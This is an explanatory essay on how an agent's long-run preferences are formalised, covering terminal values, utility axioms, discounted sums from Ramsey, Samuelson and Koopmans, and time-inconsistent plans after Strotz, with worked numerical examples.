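# How an agent's long-run preferences are formalised and how value is added up over time

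## What a terminal value is and how it is written as a utility function

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The agent is usually a person, but can be anything able to deliberate and act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it, the theory concerns only whether an agent's attitudes are consistent with one another, and sets aside which desires are worth having. Under the orthodox version, expected utility theory, an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, judged by the agent's own beliefs and desires.

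Textbook cases mostly involve one choice and one result, but people often want things that take years. Someone who starts a pension or a novel has to compare what happens next month with what happens in twenty years, when she may want different things. Economists have had formulas for this comparison since the 1920s, and philosophers and computer scientists later added theorems and objections. Two problems recur in this work. The first is how to combine value at different times into a single ranking. The second is whether an agent should judge its future by the values it has now or by the values it will have then.

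### Ends and means

A terminal value is something you want for its own sake. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gives the example of wanting chocolate. You put your car keys in your pocket so that you can drive to the supermarket and get some. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, so you take the keys out again and order a chocolate pizza. Chocolate is the terminal value here, while the keys have instrumental value, which lasts only as long as you believe that they lead to chocolate.

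One could then ask what the chocolate is for. The answer might be pleasure, but then what is the pleasure for? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives a similar series in which helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. The series has to stop at something whose goodness does not come from anything further. Philosophers call such a thing intrinsically good, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* gives "terminal value" as another name for intrinsic value. In decision theory it helps to distinguish the two, because intrinsic value is usually considered a moral notion, while a terminal value is a fact about an agent. A collector who wants a complete run of 1950s bus tickets for its own sake has a terminal value, regardless of whether anyone else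 values the tickets.

Wanting something for its own sake does not mean wanting it at any price. Yudkowsky imagines having a sister with pneumonia. He wants her to live, and he wants to give her penicillin only because it would cure her. If saving her somehow led a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would not do it, and yet her life is no mere means to the survival of the Earth. Ordinary English copes badly with this, and a small formalism copes better. List the outcomes and give each a utility: 1 if the sister lives, 0 if she dies. Then write down how likely each action makes each outcome. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, which comes to 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it. (The black hole is simply another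 outcome, "sister lives and Earth is gone", with its own very low number.)

Outcomes have utility, and actions have expected utility. The terminal value is expressed in the utility function. Penicillin's instrumental value comes entirely from its effect on the probabilities of outcomes, since penicillin does not appear in the utility function.

### Where the numbers come from

The numbers 1 and 0 look arbitrary, and so does the rule of multiplying by probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified both in 1944 with a theorem that starts from preferences alone. The preferences are over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities, and they have to meet four axioms:

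- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in the place of A inside a larger lottery, and leaving the rest alone, never makes that lottery worse.

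An agent's preferences meet these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. The agent does not need to calculate expected utilities or know that the function exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three holidays to show how the numbers are assigned. You like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If you would be equally happy with Bangkok or a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok gets 3/4. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 without changing any of your choices. The function is therefore unique except for its scale and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature on different scales. This means that no outcome has an absolute amount of utility, and that one person's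 numbers can't be compared with another's without further assumptions.

Until the early twentieth century, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, most people took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure and the absence of pain. The 1944 utility numbers instead represent preferences, which can be for anything.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proof, for both existence and uniqueness, in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The mathematics is therefore secure, but people do dispute the axioms. The best-known objection, from the French economist Maurice Allais, is to independence. Suppose one of 100 tickets is drawn. One option pays $2400 whichever ticket it is; the other pays $2500 on 33 tickets, $2400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure $2400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either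 option, many of the same people switch to the gamble for $2500. In both cases the 66 tickets pay the same under either option, so by independence they should not affect the choice.

Independence has some appeal because only one outcome of a lottery occurs, whereas Monday and Tuesday both happen. Valuing Tuesday without regard to what Monday was like requires an assumption that is not part of the theorem. This assumption is separability over time, meaning that the value of what happens in one period does not depend on what happens in others.

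### States, histories and stages

The theorem also leaves open what counts as an outcome. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Aggregating utility across time* (2024), illustrates the options with a chess player who wants to win but also prefers some wins to others. Perhaps she enjoys a novel position at move 23, or having surprised her opponent at move 38.

If a player's utility function takes only the final state as its input, it assigns the same number to every win and another number to every loss. It leaves out everything she cares about in how the game was played.

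She could instead score each stage of the game, with the win worth 50, a novel position 2, a surprise 1 and every other move 0. A won game with one novel position and one surprise then totals 53. Each score is a stage utility, and the rule for combining them, here a plain sum, is the aggregation rule. This approach is popular in artificial intelligence, especially in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards that serve as stage utilities. But a plain sum counts a surprise at move 38 as 1 whatever came before it, and she may have enjoyed it only because she had been losing since move 20.

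The remaining option is to assign one number to the history, the whole game from first move to last, without assuming that the number splits into parts. Schwarz favours this option, which includes the other two as special cases, since a function of the whole game may depend only on the last position or may be a sum over moves. This generality is also a drawback, because a utility function over histories can fit any behaviour.

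The distinction between stage utilities and utilities over histories is less sharp than the chess example suggests. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) let the stage utility at each step depend on everything that has happened up to that step. The chess player's surprise can then be worth more after a bad middle game. In a game that ends, one could even assign the value of the entire game to the final move, so that the sum over stages is a utility over histories. Terminology also varies. *Utility versus Reward function* reserves "reward" for a function of past actions and observations, and "utility" for a function of states of the world.

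A stranger consequence of summing is that the ranking can depend on where the zero point is set, which Schwarz illustrates with lives instead of games. A long life of eleven stages worth 1 each totals 11, and beats a short life of a single stage worth 10. Subtracting 2 from every stage is harmless under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but the long life then totals −11 and the short one 8, so the ranking reverses. Averaging removes the dependence on the zero but can also give odd rankings. If a life has six stages worth 10 each, adding one miserable stage of −5 leaves an average of about 7.9, while adding three tolerable stages of 3 leaves about 7.7, so averaging ranks the life with the miserable stage higher.

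Schwarz concludes that rationality cannot demand either rule. The zero-point example alone supports a narrower conclusion, that moving the zero can change how summing ranks the available histories only if they differ in their number of stages. If they all have the same number, moving the zero adds the same amount to every total. When a choice affects how many stages there will be, summing requires a meaningful zero, such as the value of a stage that is no better or worse than not having it. Even then, a very long, barely tolerable life can have a higher total than a short, happy one, and Schwarz thinks it is plainly rational to prefer the short one.

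### Three things "time-indexed" can mean

People who call a value "time-indexed" may have quite different things in mind.

A terminal value may mention a date. Suppose Ines wants her kitchen wall to be blue on Friday. Her utility function gives 1 to every history in which the wall is blue that day and 0 to the rest. Because the date is part of what she wants, the function is the same whether she consults it on Monday or on the following Sunday. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) uses the phrase "time-dependent utility" in discussing decisions under time pressure. The phrase can have this sense there too, since an act may be worth more early than late and a single unchanging function can record the difference.

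The weights may instead depend on the date of judging. Suppose Ines wants the wall blue every day but cares less about days further off, so that each day of delay halves the weight. Judged from Monday, Friday's wall counts for one sixteenth. Judged from Thursday, it counts for one half. The weight changes because Friday is closer, though her opinion of blue walls is the same. Everitt and colleagues use weights of this sort, giving a later step k the weight γ^(k−t) at time t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

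The utility function itself may also change over time. On Monday Ines likes blue, but from Wednesday on she prefers green. The number she gives to the same wall has changed, which did not happen in the other two cases.

An agent with a fixed utility function can behave very differently from one day to the next, so a change in behaviour is easily mistaken for a change in the utility function. The person who pocketed the car keys and then took them out again wanted chocolate throughout; only a belief about the supermarket changed. In the penicillin example, if the doctor learns of an allergy that cuts the chance of survival with the drug to 0.1, the best action changes from giving the drug to withholding it, while the utilities stay at 1 and 0. Behaviour can also change with circumstances, as when a chess player who wants to win attacks in one position and defends in the next.

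Learning can also change how an agent acts without changing its terminal values. Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a rule that selects an action for each possible history, so the same rule can select a different action as the history grows. They point out that standard learning algorithms follow a single policy in this sense, even though their action in a given state changes as they learn. Showing that an agent's terminal values have changed therefore requires ruling out that it has learned something or that its situation is different.

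### Judging the future by present or by later values

Suppose the utility function will change. Let t0 be the moment of judging, s_t the state of the world at time t, and V_t the function the agent uses to value states at time t. E stands for the expected value, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

Current-utility evaluation is

E[sum over t of V_t0(s_t)]

The formula adds up how good the state is at each time from now on, according to the utility function the agent has now, and takes the expected value of the total.

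Future-utility evaluation is

E[sum over t of V_t(s_t)]

The formula scores the state at each time from now on with the utility function the agent will have at that time, adds up the scores, and takes the expected value of the total.

The two formulas differ only in one subscript. Suppose Ines chooses on Monday morning whether to paint a wall blue or green, and the colour stays until the end of Friday. On Monday and Tuesday she values blue at 1 a day and green at 0, but from Wednesday to Friday she values green at 1 a day and blue at 0. Current-utility evaluation applies her Monday values to all five days, so blue scores 5 and green 0, and she paints the wall blue. Future-utility evaluation applies the values she will hold on each day, so blue scores 2 and green 3, and she paints it green. If her tastes stayed the same, V_t would equal V_t0 at every t and the formulas would agree.

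The future-utility total also adds numbers from different utility functions, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not put them on a common scale. Halving all of Ines's numbers from Wednesday on changes none of the preferences she will have on those days, but it lowers green's total to 1.5, against 2 for blue. Anyone who uses the formula therefore needs some other way to decide how the numbers of earlier and later selves compare. Everitt and colleagues restrict every utility function to the range from 0 to 1.

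Their versions of the two formulas differ slightly from those above. The stage utility depends on the history so far as well as the present state, and in the future-utility version the agent's actions can select the function used to evaluate outcomes, which is a form of self-modification. They also multiply each term by the weight γ^(k−t), so if no stage is worth more than 1, the total never exceeds 1/(1−γ). Without these weights, a blue wall in a hundred years would count as much as one tomorrow, and the sum over an endless future could grow without limit.

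## 1928 to 1960: the discounted sum and its axioms

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save, and found a way to handle an endless future without any such weights. He imagined a community that lasts for ever, never changes in size or tastes, and can give up enjoyment now to build up capital and enjoy more later. He assumed that one can work out the enjoyment at each time separately and then add it up. He refused to discount later enjoyment, calling such discounting "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on a weak imagination.

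Undiscounted totals can be infinite, and infinite totals can't be compared, so Ramsey looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from "bliss", his name for the highest obtainable rate of enjoyment. He argued that such a maximum exists because economic causes can produce only a certain amount of enjoyment per year. A community that reaches bliss after thirty years has a finite total shortfall, because nothing is added to it after that. Ramsey ranked a community that stays one unit below bliss for ever infinitely lower, since its total shortfall is infinite.

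From this he derived the rule that the rate of saving, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption (the utility of one more pound spent), should equal bliss minus the present rate of enjoyment. John Maynard Keynes showed him a short way to derive it. If a community that saves z pounds a year spends one pound more, it gains the marginal utility of a pound. But it then needs an extra 1/z of a year to make up the saving, so it reaches bliss that much later and loses 1/z of the yearly gap between bliss and present enjoyment. At the best rate of saving, the gain equals the loss.

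Ramsey tried the rule on a family with £500 a year, using invented utilities in which bliss has a value of 8. If the family saves £300 and spends £200, its utility is 3, which is 5 short of bliss. Spending another pound would add about 1/60, and 300 times 1/60 equals the shortfall of 5, so £300 is the amount the rule requires. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

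Later in the paper Ramsey allowed discounting, but only at a constant rate. At about three quarters of one per cent a year, enjoyment a century away counts half as much as enjoyment now. Suppose people in 1928 used a higher rate for the first fifty years and a lower one after that. They would compare enjoyment in 2000 with enjoyment in 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would use the higher one. The generations would then disagree, although Ramsey had assumed they all have the same preferences.

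### Samuelson's formula

The formula that economists went on to use comes from a five-page article that the American economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write it for separate periods as

U_t(c_t, ..., c_T) = sum over k from 0 to T − t of D(k) · u(c_(t+k)), with D(k) = (1/(1+ρ))^k

Here c_(t+k) is what the person consumes k periods from now, u gives the stage utility of that consumption, and ρ is the discount rate. The discount function D(k) shrinks by the same factor, 1/(1+ρ), every period, so this is geometric discounting. That factor is the γ of the previous section.

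If ρ is 0.25, the first three weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Three periods worth 10 each then have a discounted total of 24.4. A declining sequence of 12, 10 and 8 totals about 25.1, and an improving one of 8, 10 and 12 about 23.7, although all three sequences add up to 30 without discounting.

*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) explains that Samuelson was trying to measure utility and needed the formula only as a step towards that. Samuelson imagined giving someone a sum of money to spend over a fixed period, with interest on whatever was left. If the person maximises a discounted sum, their spending stays level when the interest rate equals their discount rate, which reveals the discount rate. At other interest rates their spending rises or falls over time, and the pattern shows how fast the utility of an extra pound drops as they spend more.

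Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a total. He also denied that utility in his sense had any connection with welfare. Economists nevertheless adopted the formula almost at once, to describe behaviour and to guide public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest, since nobody had shown that it fitted the facts. Earlier writers had offered a richer psychology. In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae argued that how much people save depends on their wish to leave something to their heirs, their self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasure. Samuelson's formula represents all of these with the single parameter ρ.

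### Koopmans's axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had asked what conditions a ranking of lotteries must meet for expected utility to represent it. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Tjalling Koopmans asked a similar question about time. He considered endless programmes of consumption (x1, x2, x3, ...), where x1 is consumption in the first period, and showed that a few simple conditions imply impatience for broad classes of programmes. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* states the conditions for a social planner, but they can equally apply to one person.

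Continuity means that a slight change to a programme changes its utility only slightly, so it rules out absolute priorities. Someone who ranks every painless programme above every programme containing any pain, and considers pleasure only to break ties, would violate it. For her, adding even the faintest pinprick to a splendid painless programme would move it below endless boredom.

Sensitivity means that some change in the first period alone affects the utility of the whole programme. This excludes ranking programmes by their long-run average, because one period has no effect on an average over infinitely many. According to HET Website, the axiom also matters ethically, because a planner who ignored single periods could starve the first generation for the sake of a permanent improvement and count the loss as nothing.

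Separability over time requires that how someone ranks options for the first period not depend on what comes later, and that how she ranks later programmes not depend on the first period. This excludes a taste for variety. As Frederick and colleagues point out, it implies that whether you want Italian or Thai food tonight should not depend on whether you ate Italian last night. Samuelson conceded in 1952 that yesterday's wine affects how one compares wine with milk today, and Koopmans did not claim that the assumption was very realistic either.

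Separability also rules out valuing improvement for its own sake. Suppose someone adds up the values of the stages of a life and gives a bonus of 2 for every rise from one stage to the next. If the first stage is worth 1, she prefers to continue with 3 and 4 (total 12) rather than 5 and 3 (total 11). If the first stage is worth 3, the same continuations total 12 and 13, so she prefers 5 and 3. Her ranking of the later stages therefore depends on the first one. Many people seem to think this way. In the experiments that Frederick and colleagues review, people often choose improving sequences over declining ones and generally don't regard such choices as mistakes.

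Everitt and colleagues let each stage's utility depend on everything before it. This keeps the sum but gives up separability in Koopmans's sense, where a period's utility depends only on consumption in that period.

Stationarity requires that if two programmes are identical in the first period, their ranking stays the same when you remove that period from both and move everything else one period earlier. Someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must therefore also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

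Stationarity rules out caring about particular dates. Suppose today is Ines's birthday and she would rather have champagne today than tomorrow. She must then also prefer champagne tomorrow to champagne the day after, although both miss her birthday and she may not care which she gets. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* gives another example of a preference that violates stationarity. You might prefer fish, vegetables, fish to vegetables, fish, vegetables, but switch if both plans had to start with an extra fish dinner, because you don't like eating fish two days running. This violates separability too, since what you eat on the shared first day changes your preference. All the comparisons in these examples are made on the same day. Whether a person's plans change as time passes is a separate question, which economists took up from 1955.

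Koopmans also assumed that there is a best programme and a worst one, so utility has an upper and a lower limit.

Separability and stationarity together lead to his central equation. By the first half of separability, a number u(x1) can record how good the first period is, whatever follows. By the second half, another number can record how good the rest is, whatever came first. Stationarity means that the rest ranks exactly as it would if it began today, so U itself can provide the second number:

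U(x1, x2, x3, ...) = V(u(x1), U(x2, x3, ...))

V is a function that combines the two numbers and increases with each. (It is unrelated to V_t in the previous section.) Such an equation is called a recursion because U appears on both sides. To value a programme, you value its first period and apply U to the rest.

### From the recursion to a sum

The recursion need not be a discounted sum, because the weight someone gives to the future can still fall as she enjoys today more. Suppose there are three kinds of day: plain days worth 0, ordinary days worth 5 and feast days worth 10. She could multiply the value of the future by 0.8 after a plain day, 0.7 after an ordinary day and 0.5 after a feast day, then add today's enjoyment, and still satisfy all the conditions so far.

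Suppose she must choose between a feast followed by a plain day and two ordinary days. If only plain days come afterwards, the feast plan is worth 10 and the ordinary plan 8.5. If endless feasts come afterwards, the feast plan is worth 18 and the ordinary plan 18.3. Her preference about the first two days therefore depends on what happens from the third day on.

The further assumption that excludes this is that the choice between two ways of filling the first two periods never depends on what comes later. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call it initial-tradeoff independence. With this assumption, one can choose the utility scale so that V(u, U) = u + γU. Applying the recursion again and again then gives

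U(x1, x2, x3, ...) = u(x1) + γu(x2) + γ²u(x3) + ...

which is Samuelson's sum for an endless future.

This rests on a general result that Gérard Debreu published in 1960. It applies to preferences that are continuous and depend on at least three periods. If the ranking of options for any set of periods never depends on what happens in the others, the preferences can be represented by a sum of functions u1, u2, u3 and so on, one for each period. This property, called additive separability, allows the functions to differ, so Tuesday's wine could count for more than Monday's and Wednesday's for less than either. With stationarity, the ranking stays the same when everything moves back by one period, so each function must be the previous one multiplied by a fixed γ, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Bleichrodt and colleagues found that, given stationarity, the separability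 condition only has to be assumed for the first two periods, because stationarity extends it to the second and third, the third and fourth, and so on.

The factor γ has to be below 1 because the programme is endless. If an improvement on the first day is worth 1, the same improvement every day adds 1 + γ + γ² + ..., which grows without limit unless γ is below 1. Koopmans's impatience therefore follows from the conditions, without a separate assumption that people prefer enjoyment sooner.

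By applying the axioms to every possible programme, he unintentionally forced stage utility to have an upper limit, as Bleichrodt and colleagues point out. Without a limit, stage utilities could run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and if γ were 0.5, every discounted term would be 1 and the total would be infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues fix this by ranking only programmes that are exactly as good as some constant programme and whose very distant future has little effect on the ranking. The discounted sum then works even if stage utility has no upper limit.

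All of this assumes the same function u in every period, though Frederick and colleagues note that most economists would admit that tastes change. Koopmans's axioms cannot help to choose between current-utility and future-utility evaluation, because the two agree when tastes are fixed. Webb has since given axioms that justify using a schedule of discount rates whether or not utility changes over time. But these axioms concern the weights on different periods, so someone who expects her tastes to change still has to decide which tastes to apply.

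### Should later enjoyment count for less?

A pure time preference is a preference for having the same enjoyment sooner because it is sooner. It is easy to confuse with other reasons for wanting things early. Ramsey noted that anyone who can borrow and lend at 5 per cent will be equally pleased with £100 now and £105 in a year, whatever they think about future enjoyment. Someone may also want the money now because they might not live to spend it, or because they expect to be richer next year and need it less.

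Because choices about money mix these reasons, Shane Frederick asked 228 people to imagine a job with pleasant and unpleasant days. On average, they found 20 extra good days this year as attractive as 21 next year or 40 in five years. Frederick and colleagues calculate a yearly discount rate of 5 per cent from the first comparison and 15 per cent from the second. The figures suggest that people discount pleasant experiences, but not at a constant rate.

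Many philosophers think people shouldn't discount the future. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* quotes John Rawls, who followed Henry Sidgwick in holding that reason requires equal concern for all parts of one's life. Rawls allowed people to prefer a nearer good because it is more certain, but not merely because it is nearer. The economist Arthur Pigou thought that people see future pleasures as smaller than they are, as if through a faulty telescope. He wanted the State to protect the future from "our irrational discounting" (quoted on HET Website).

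Ramsey showed that if a community's discount rate is higher than the interest rate, it uses up its capital and its consumption sinks towards bare subsistence. He also showed that if families live for ever and discount at different rates, society ends up in two classes, with the thrifty at bliss and everyone else barely surviving. Yet Ramsey himself seems to have discounted the future in an earlier after-dinner talk at Cambridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk was about Ramsey's personal attitude, while the 1928 paper was about what a society should do.

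On the other side, several economists have argued that without discounting nobody would consume anything. If savings earn interest and later enjoyment counts in full, it always seems better to wait another year. Frederick and colleagues reply that this requires people to live for ever and to get almost as much from the thousandth pound as from the first. A related argument is that if every generation in an endless future counts equally, a tiny gain to all later ones can justify ruining the present one. This is a problem for adding up value over an endless future, and economists worked on it from 1965. But it gives someone with forty years to live no reason to care less about the last ten.

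Derek Parfit's argument does apply to a single life. He thought that people care less about their distant future because fewer of their present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it, and that this is not irrational. Frederick and colleagues consider this the best case for pure time preference. Frederick looked for a link between people's discount rates for money and how similar they felt to themselves five years earlier or later, and found none. This doesn't refute Parfit, who was writing about what is reasonable, not what people do. But his argument doesn't support a constant discount rate. People can change a great deal in one year and hardly at all in the next ten, and the rate would have to vary with those changes.

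*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* tries to defend geometric discounting by deriving stationarity from a strict form of the view that timing doesn't matter in itself. If the derivation works, it supports a constant discount rate but doesn't determine how high it should be, so the rate could still be zero, as Ramsey chose.

### Sums, averages and whole histories

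Koopmans's programmes are all infinite, so adding 1 to every stage utility raises every discounted total by 1/(1−γ) and leaves the ranking unchanged. Actual lives differ in length, so the choice of zero point can change their ranking, even with discounting. In Schwarz's example, one life has eleven stages worth 1 each and another has a single stage worth 10. With γ at 0.9, the long life totals about 6.9 and ranks below the short one. Adding 1 to every stage raises the totals to about 13.7 and 11, so the long life ranks higher.

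Averaging avoids the problem with the zero point, but *Aggregating utility across time* describes a worse result than the one about the miserable final stage. A life with many stages at −10 has a higher average than a life with a single stage at −11, so averaging implies that a person should accept many stages at −10 to avoid one slightly worse stage. A plain sum ranks these two lives sensibly, but it still ranks the long, barely tolerable life above the short, happy one.

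Schwarz would instead attach utility to whole histories, as a measure of how strongly the agent prefers one history to others. Since preferences can change, he adds that the ones relevant to her first choice must be those she has when she makes it. This amounts to current-utility evaluation without the sum over stages. He gives little argument for relying on present preferences, though someone who expects to want different things later might well ask why her present wishes should determine the choice.

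Schwarz draws a similar conclusion for ethics. If moral value is the total well-being of all the stages of people's lives, and nobody else is affected, you have a duty to choose the long, barely tolerable life. He finds this incredible, and suggests that utilitarians should value whole lives instead. He then wonders why they should still add up value across different people.

He sees no such way out for beliefs. Suppose you want your future beliefs to be as accurate as possible, and a fair coin decides tonight whether you die soon after waking (heads) or live a long life (tails). If you live, you will forget what the coin meant and keep the degree of belief in heads, x, that you woke up with. Inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth. If heads means one future belief state and tails means nine, the expected total inaccuracy is lowest when x is 0.1, so you should plan to wake up almost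 sure of tails, though the coin is fair. Averaging the inaccuracy also goes wrong. In a version where surviving soon tells you how the coin landed, it implies that you should plan to wake up confident of heads.

For preferences, valuing whole histories fits the cases better, but it makes planning harder. If you have two options on each of ten days, there are 1,024 possible histories. When the total is a sum and no day's choice affects another day, you need only twenty numbers and can pick the better option each day. Koopmans's recursion is nearly as convenient when the total isn't a sum. Since V increases with the value of what remains, you can find the best plan for the last day, then for the last two, and work back to the first. With an arbitrary ranking of histories, you may have to compare all 1,024, because the best way to spend the last day can depend on the other nine.

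Koopmans could derive an exact formula because he required the same pattern of preference in every period. If any ranking of whole histories is allowed, only general conditions such as completeness and transitivity remain, and these do not specify how one day's value relates to the next.

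## From 1955: plans that change although nothing new is learned

Koopmans's axioms don't settle whether someone who makes a plan today will still want to follow it next month. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz imagined a person who has a fixed stock to consume by a certain date and works out the best way to spread it over that time. Strotz concluded that if the person is free to reconsider later, he generally won't keep to the plan, even if his tastes and means have turned out exactly as he expected.

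The trouble comes from weights that depend on how far off an enjoyment is, and not from a preference for particular dates, such as a birthday. Strotz allowed for both in one formula for the value, at time τ, of a plan that runs from 0 to T:

Φ_τ = integral from 0 to T of λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

C(t) is consumption at time t. The stage utility u can depend on the date, so it can account for special days such as birthdays. λ is a sliding discount function, meaning that it depends only on the distance between t and τ. As τ advances, λ moves forward and nothing else in the formula changes.

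### A reversal in numbers

Suppose Ines gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + delay), with the delay in days. This is a case of hyperbolic discounting, whose general form is 1/(1 + κ · delay). She can have a reward worth 100 on day 30 or one worth 110 on day 31. On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, to her and the larger one 110/32, or about 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger. On day 21 both are worth 10, and from day 22 on she prefers the smaller. On day 30 the smaller is worth 100 and the larger 110/2, or 55, so she takes the smaller.

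Ines has learned nothing new, and her tastes have not changed. Under her weights, waiting from day 30 to day 31 reduces the reward's value by one thirty-second when she is a month away, and by half when day 30 arrives. With geometric discounting, every day of waiting reduces the value by the same share. If γ is 0.95, the larger reward is worth 104.5 for every 100 of the smaller one, however near they are.

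Strotz proved that geometric discounting is the only sliding discount function that never leads to such changes. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 only if the two years have the same relative weight as they did in 1956. For this to hold however far off the years are, the weights must shrink at a constant rate, so that λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, which he called the harmony case.

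The same thing happens when there is a stock to divide. Suppose Ines has 110 grams of chocolate for three days, and each day's stage utility is the logarithm of the amount she eats. The best shares are proportional to the weights, which are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so she plans to eat 60, 30 and 20 grams. On the second day she has 50 grams left, and her weights for the two remaining days are 1 and 1/2, so she now eats 33 grams and leaves 17. Strotz used the term "spendthrift" for someone who keeps revising plans in this way without noticing the pattern.

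He thought it irrational to follow yesterday's plan if it is no longer the best one today, a view that later defenders of resolute choice rejected. But he also thought a rational person had to foresee that the best plan would change and allow for it.

### Going along, binding oneself and planning around it

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives a small example that distinguishes the possible responses. Someone can buy a gym membership, which is worth −1, or go home, which is worth 0. A member can then either go home or exercise, which is worth −16 and brings benefits worth 30 one step later. The weights are again 1/(1 + delay).

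Before she buys, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, which is 1. Going home is worth 0, so joining looks better. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, which is −1, so she would rather go home.

A naive agent always starts on the plan that looks best at the moment and assumes that it will carry on with it. It buys the membership and never exercises, so it loses 1. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would go home after joining, so it doesn't buy the membership and ends with 0. If it could bind itself to exercise, it could have the plan worth 1, so at the start it would give up any amount up to 1 for a binding device that works.

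Strotz thought people use such devices all the time. His examples include Christmas clubs, which are savings schemes with poor returns, and insurance policies bought for the saving they force. He himself had his nine-month academic salary spread over twelve months, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. A more drastic example is joining the army. Strotz added that a person who binds himself should expect to regret it later, since otherwise there would have been no point in doing it. He thought people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about what they will want and what will be possible, which makes it valuable to keep options open.

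In the gym example the agent's tastes are fixed, so the current-utility and future-utility formulas of the first section, which have no weights, would give the same result. The earlier and later selves disagree only about how much each step counts. The sophisticated agent uses its later weights to predict what it will do, but judges the result only by its current weights. An agent can therefore plan around a later choice and still use current-utility evaluation.

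It is less clear whether an outsider should side with the earlier self. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate, and each year he dies and the next brother takes over. He thought that "consumer sovereignty", the principle of giving people what they want, has no meaning in such a case. In practice, he suggested letting Mr Smith commit to a division of his money between 1960 and 1970, as long as the commitment doesn't start for a couple of years, so that he has no immediate pleasure at stake when he makes it.

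Strotz also tried to calculate what a sophisticated person would do, and concluded that she acts as if her weights were geometric and shrank at the rate at which her real weights are shrinking at the present moment. But his derivation let her rearrange consumption only within a short present interval and held everything after it fixed, although eating more now leaves less for a later self to divide. The economist Robert Pollak gave the correct solution for logarithmic utility in 1968, and found that naive and sophisticated people in that case save the same amount. In the chocolate example, a sophisticated Ines knows that on the second day she will split whatever is left two to one. With logarithmic utility, those proportions don't affect how much she wants to leave, so she still eats 60 grams on the first day. With other utility functions, foresight may lead someone to save more or less.

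### A simpler model of present bias

Hyperbolic weights are awkward to calculate with, and many economists use a simpler pattern. Edmund Phelps and Pollak introduced it in 1968 for a generation that cares less about all its descendants than about itself, and David Laibson applied it to a single person in 1997. The weights are

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, ...

where δ is an ordinary geometric factor and β, which is below 1, is an extra reduction for everything that isn't immediate. With β at 0.8 and δ at 0.99, the choice between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31 goes to the larger reward on every day up to day 29, because β applies to both and cancels out. On day 30 it applies only to the larger reward, which falls to about 87, and the person takes the 100. Hyperbolic weights produce a change of mind that sets in days ahead, whereas here it comes only when one of the rewards is immediate. Laibson used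 the model to explain why people might like to hold wealth in forms that are hard to spend quickly, which work as binding devices.

### What a one-day choice can reveal

Much of the evidence for present bias comes from questions that people answer on one day. Someone who prefers $100 now to $110 in a week, but $110 in five weeks to $100 in four, seems bound to change her mind in four weeks' time. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, showed that this doesn't follow without a further assumption. Consider three questions:

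- A, asked today: $100 now or $110 in a week?
- B, asked today: $100 in four weeks or $110 in five?
- C, asked in four weeks: $100 now or $110 in a week?

Stationarity requires the same answer to A and B, and time consistency requires the same answer to B and C. The further assumption, which Halevy calls time invariance, requires the same answer to A and C, which means that only the time from the day of judging matters, not the calendar date. Any two of these conditions imply the third. So if someone answers A and B differently, we can conclude that she is time-inconsistent only if she answers A and C the same way.

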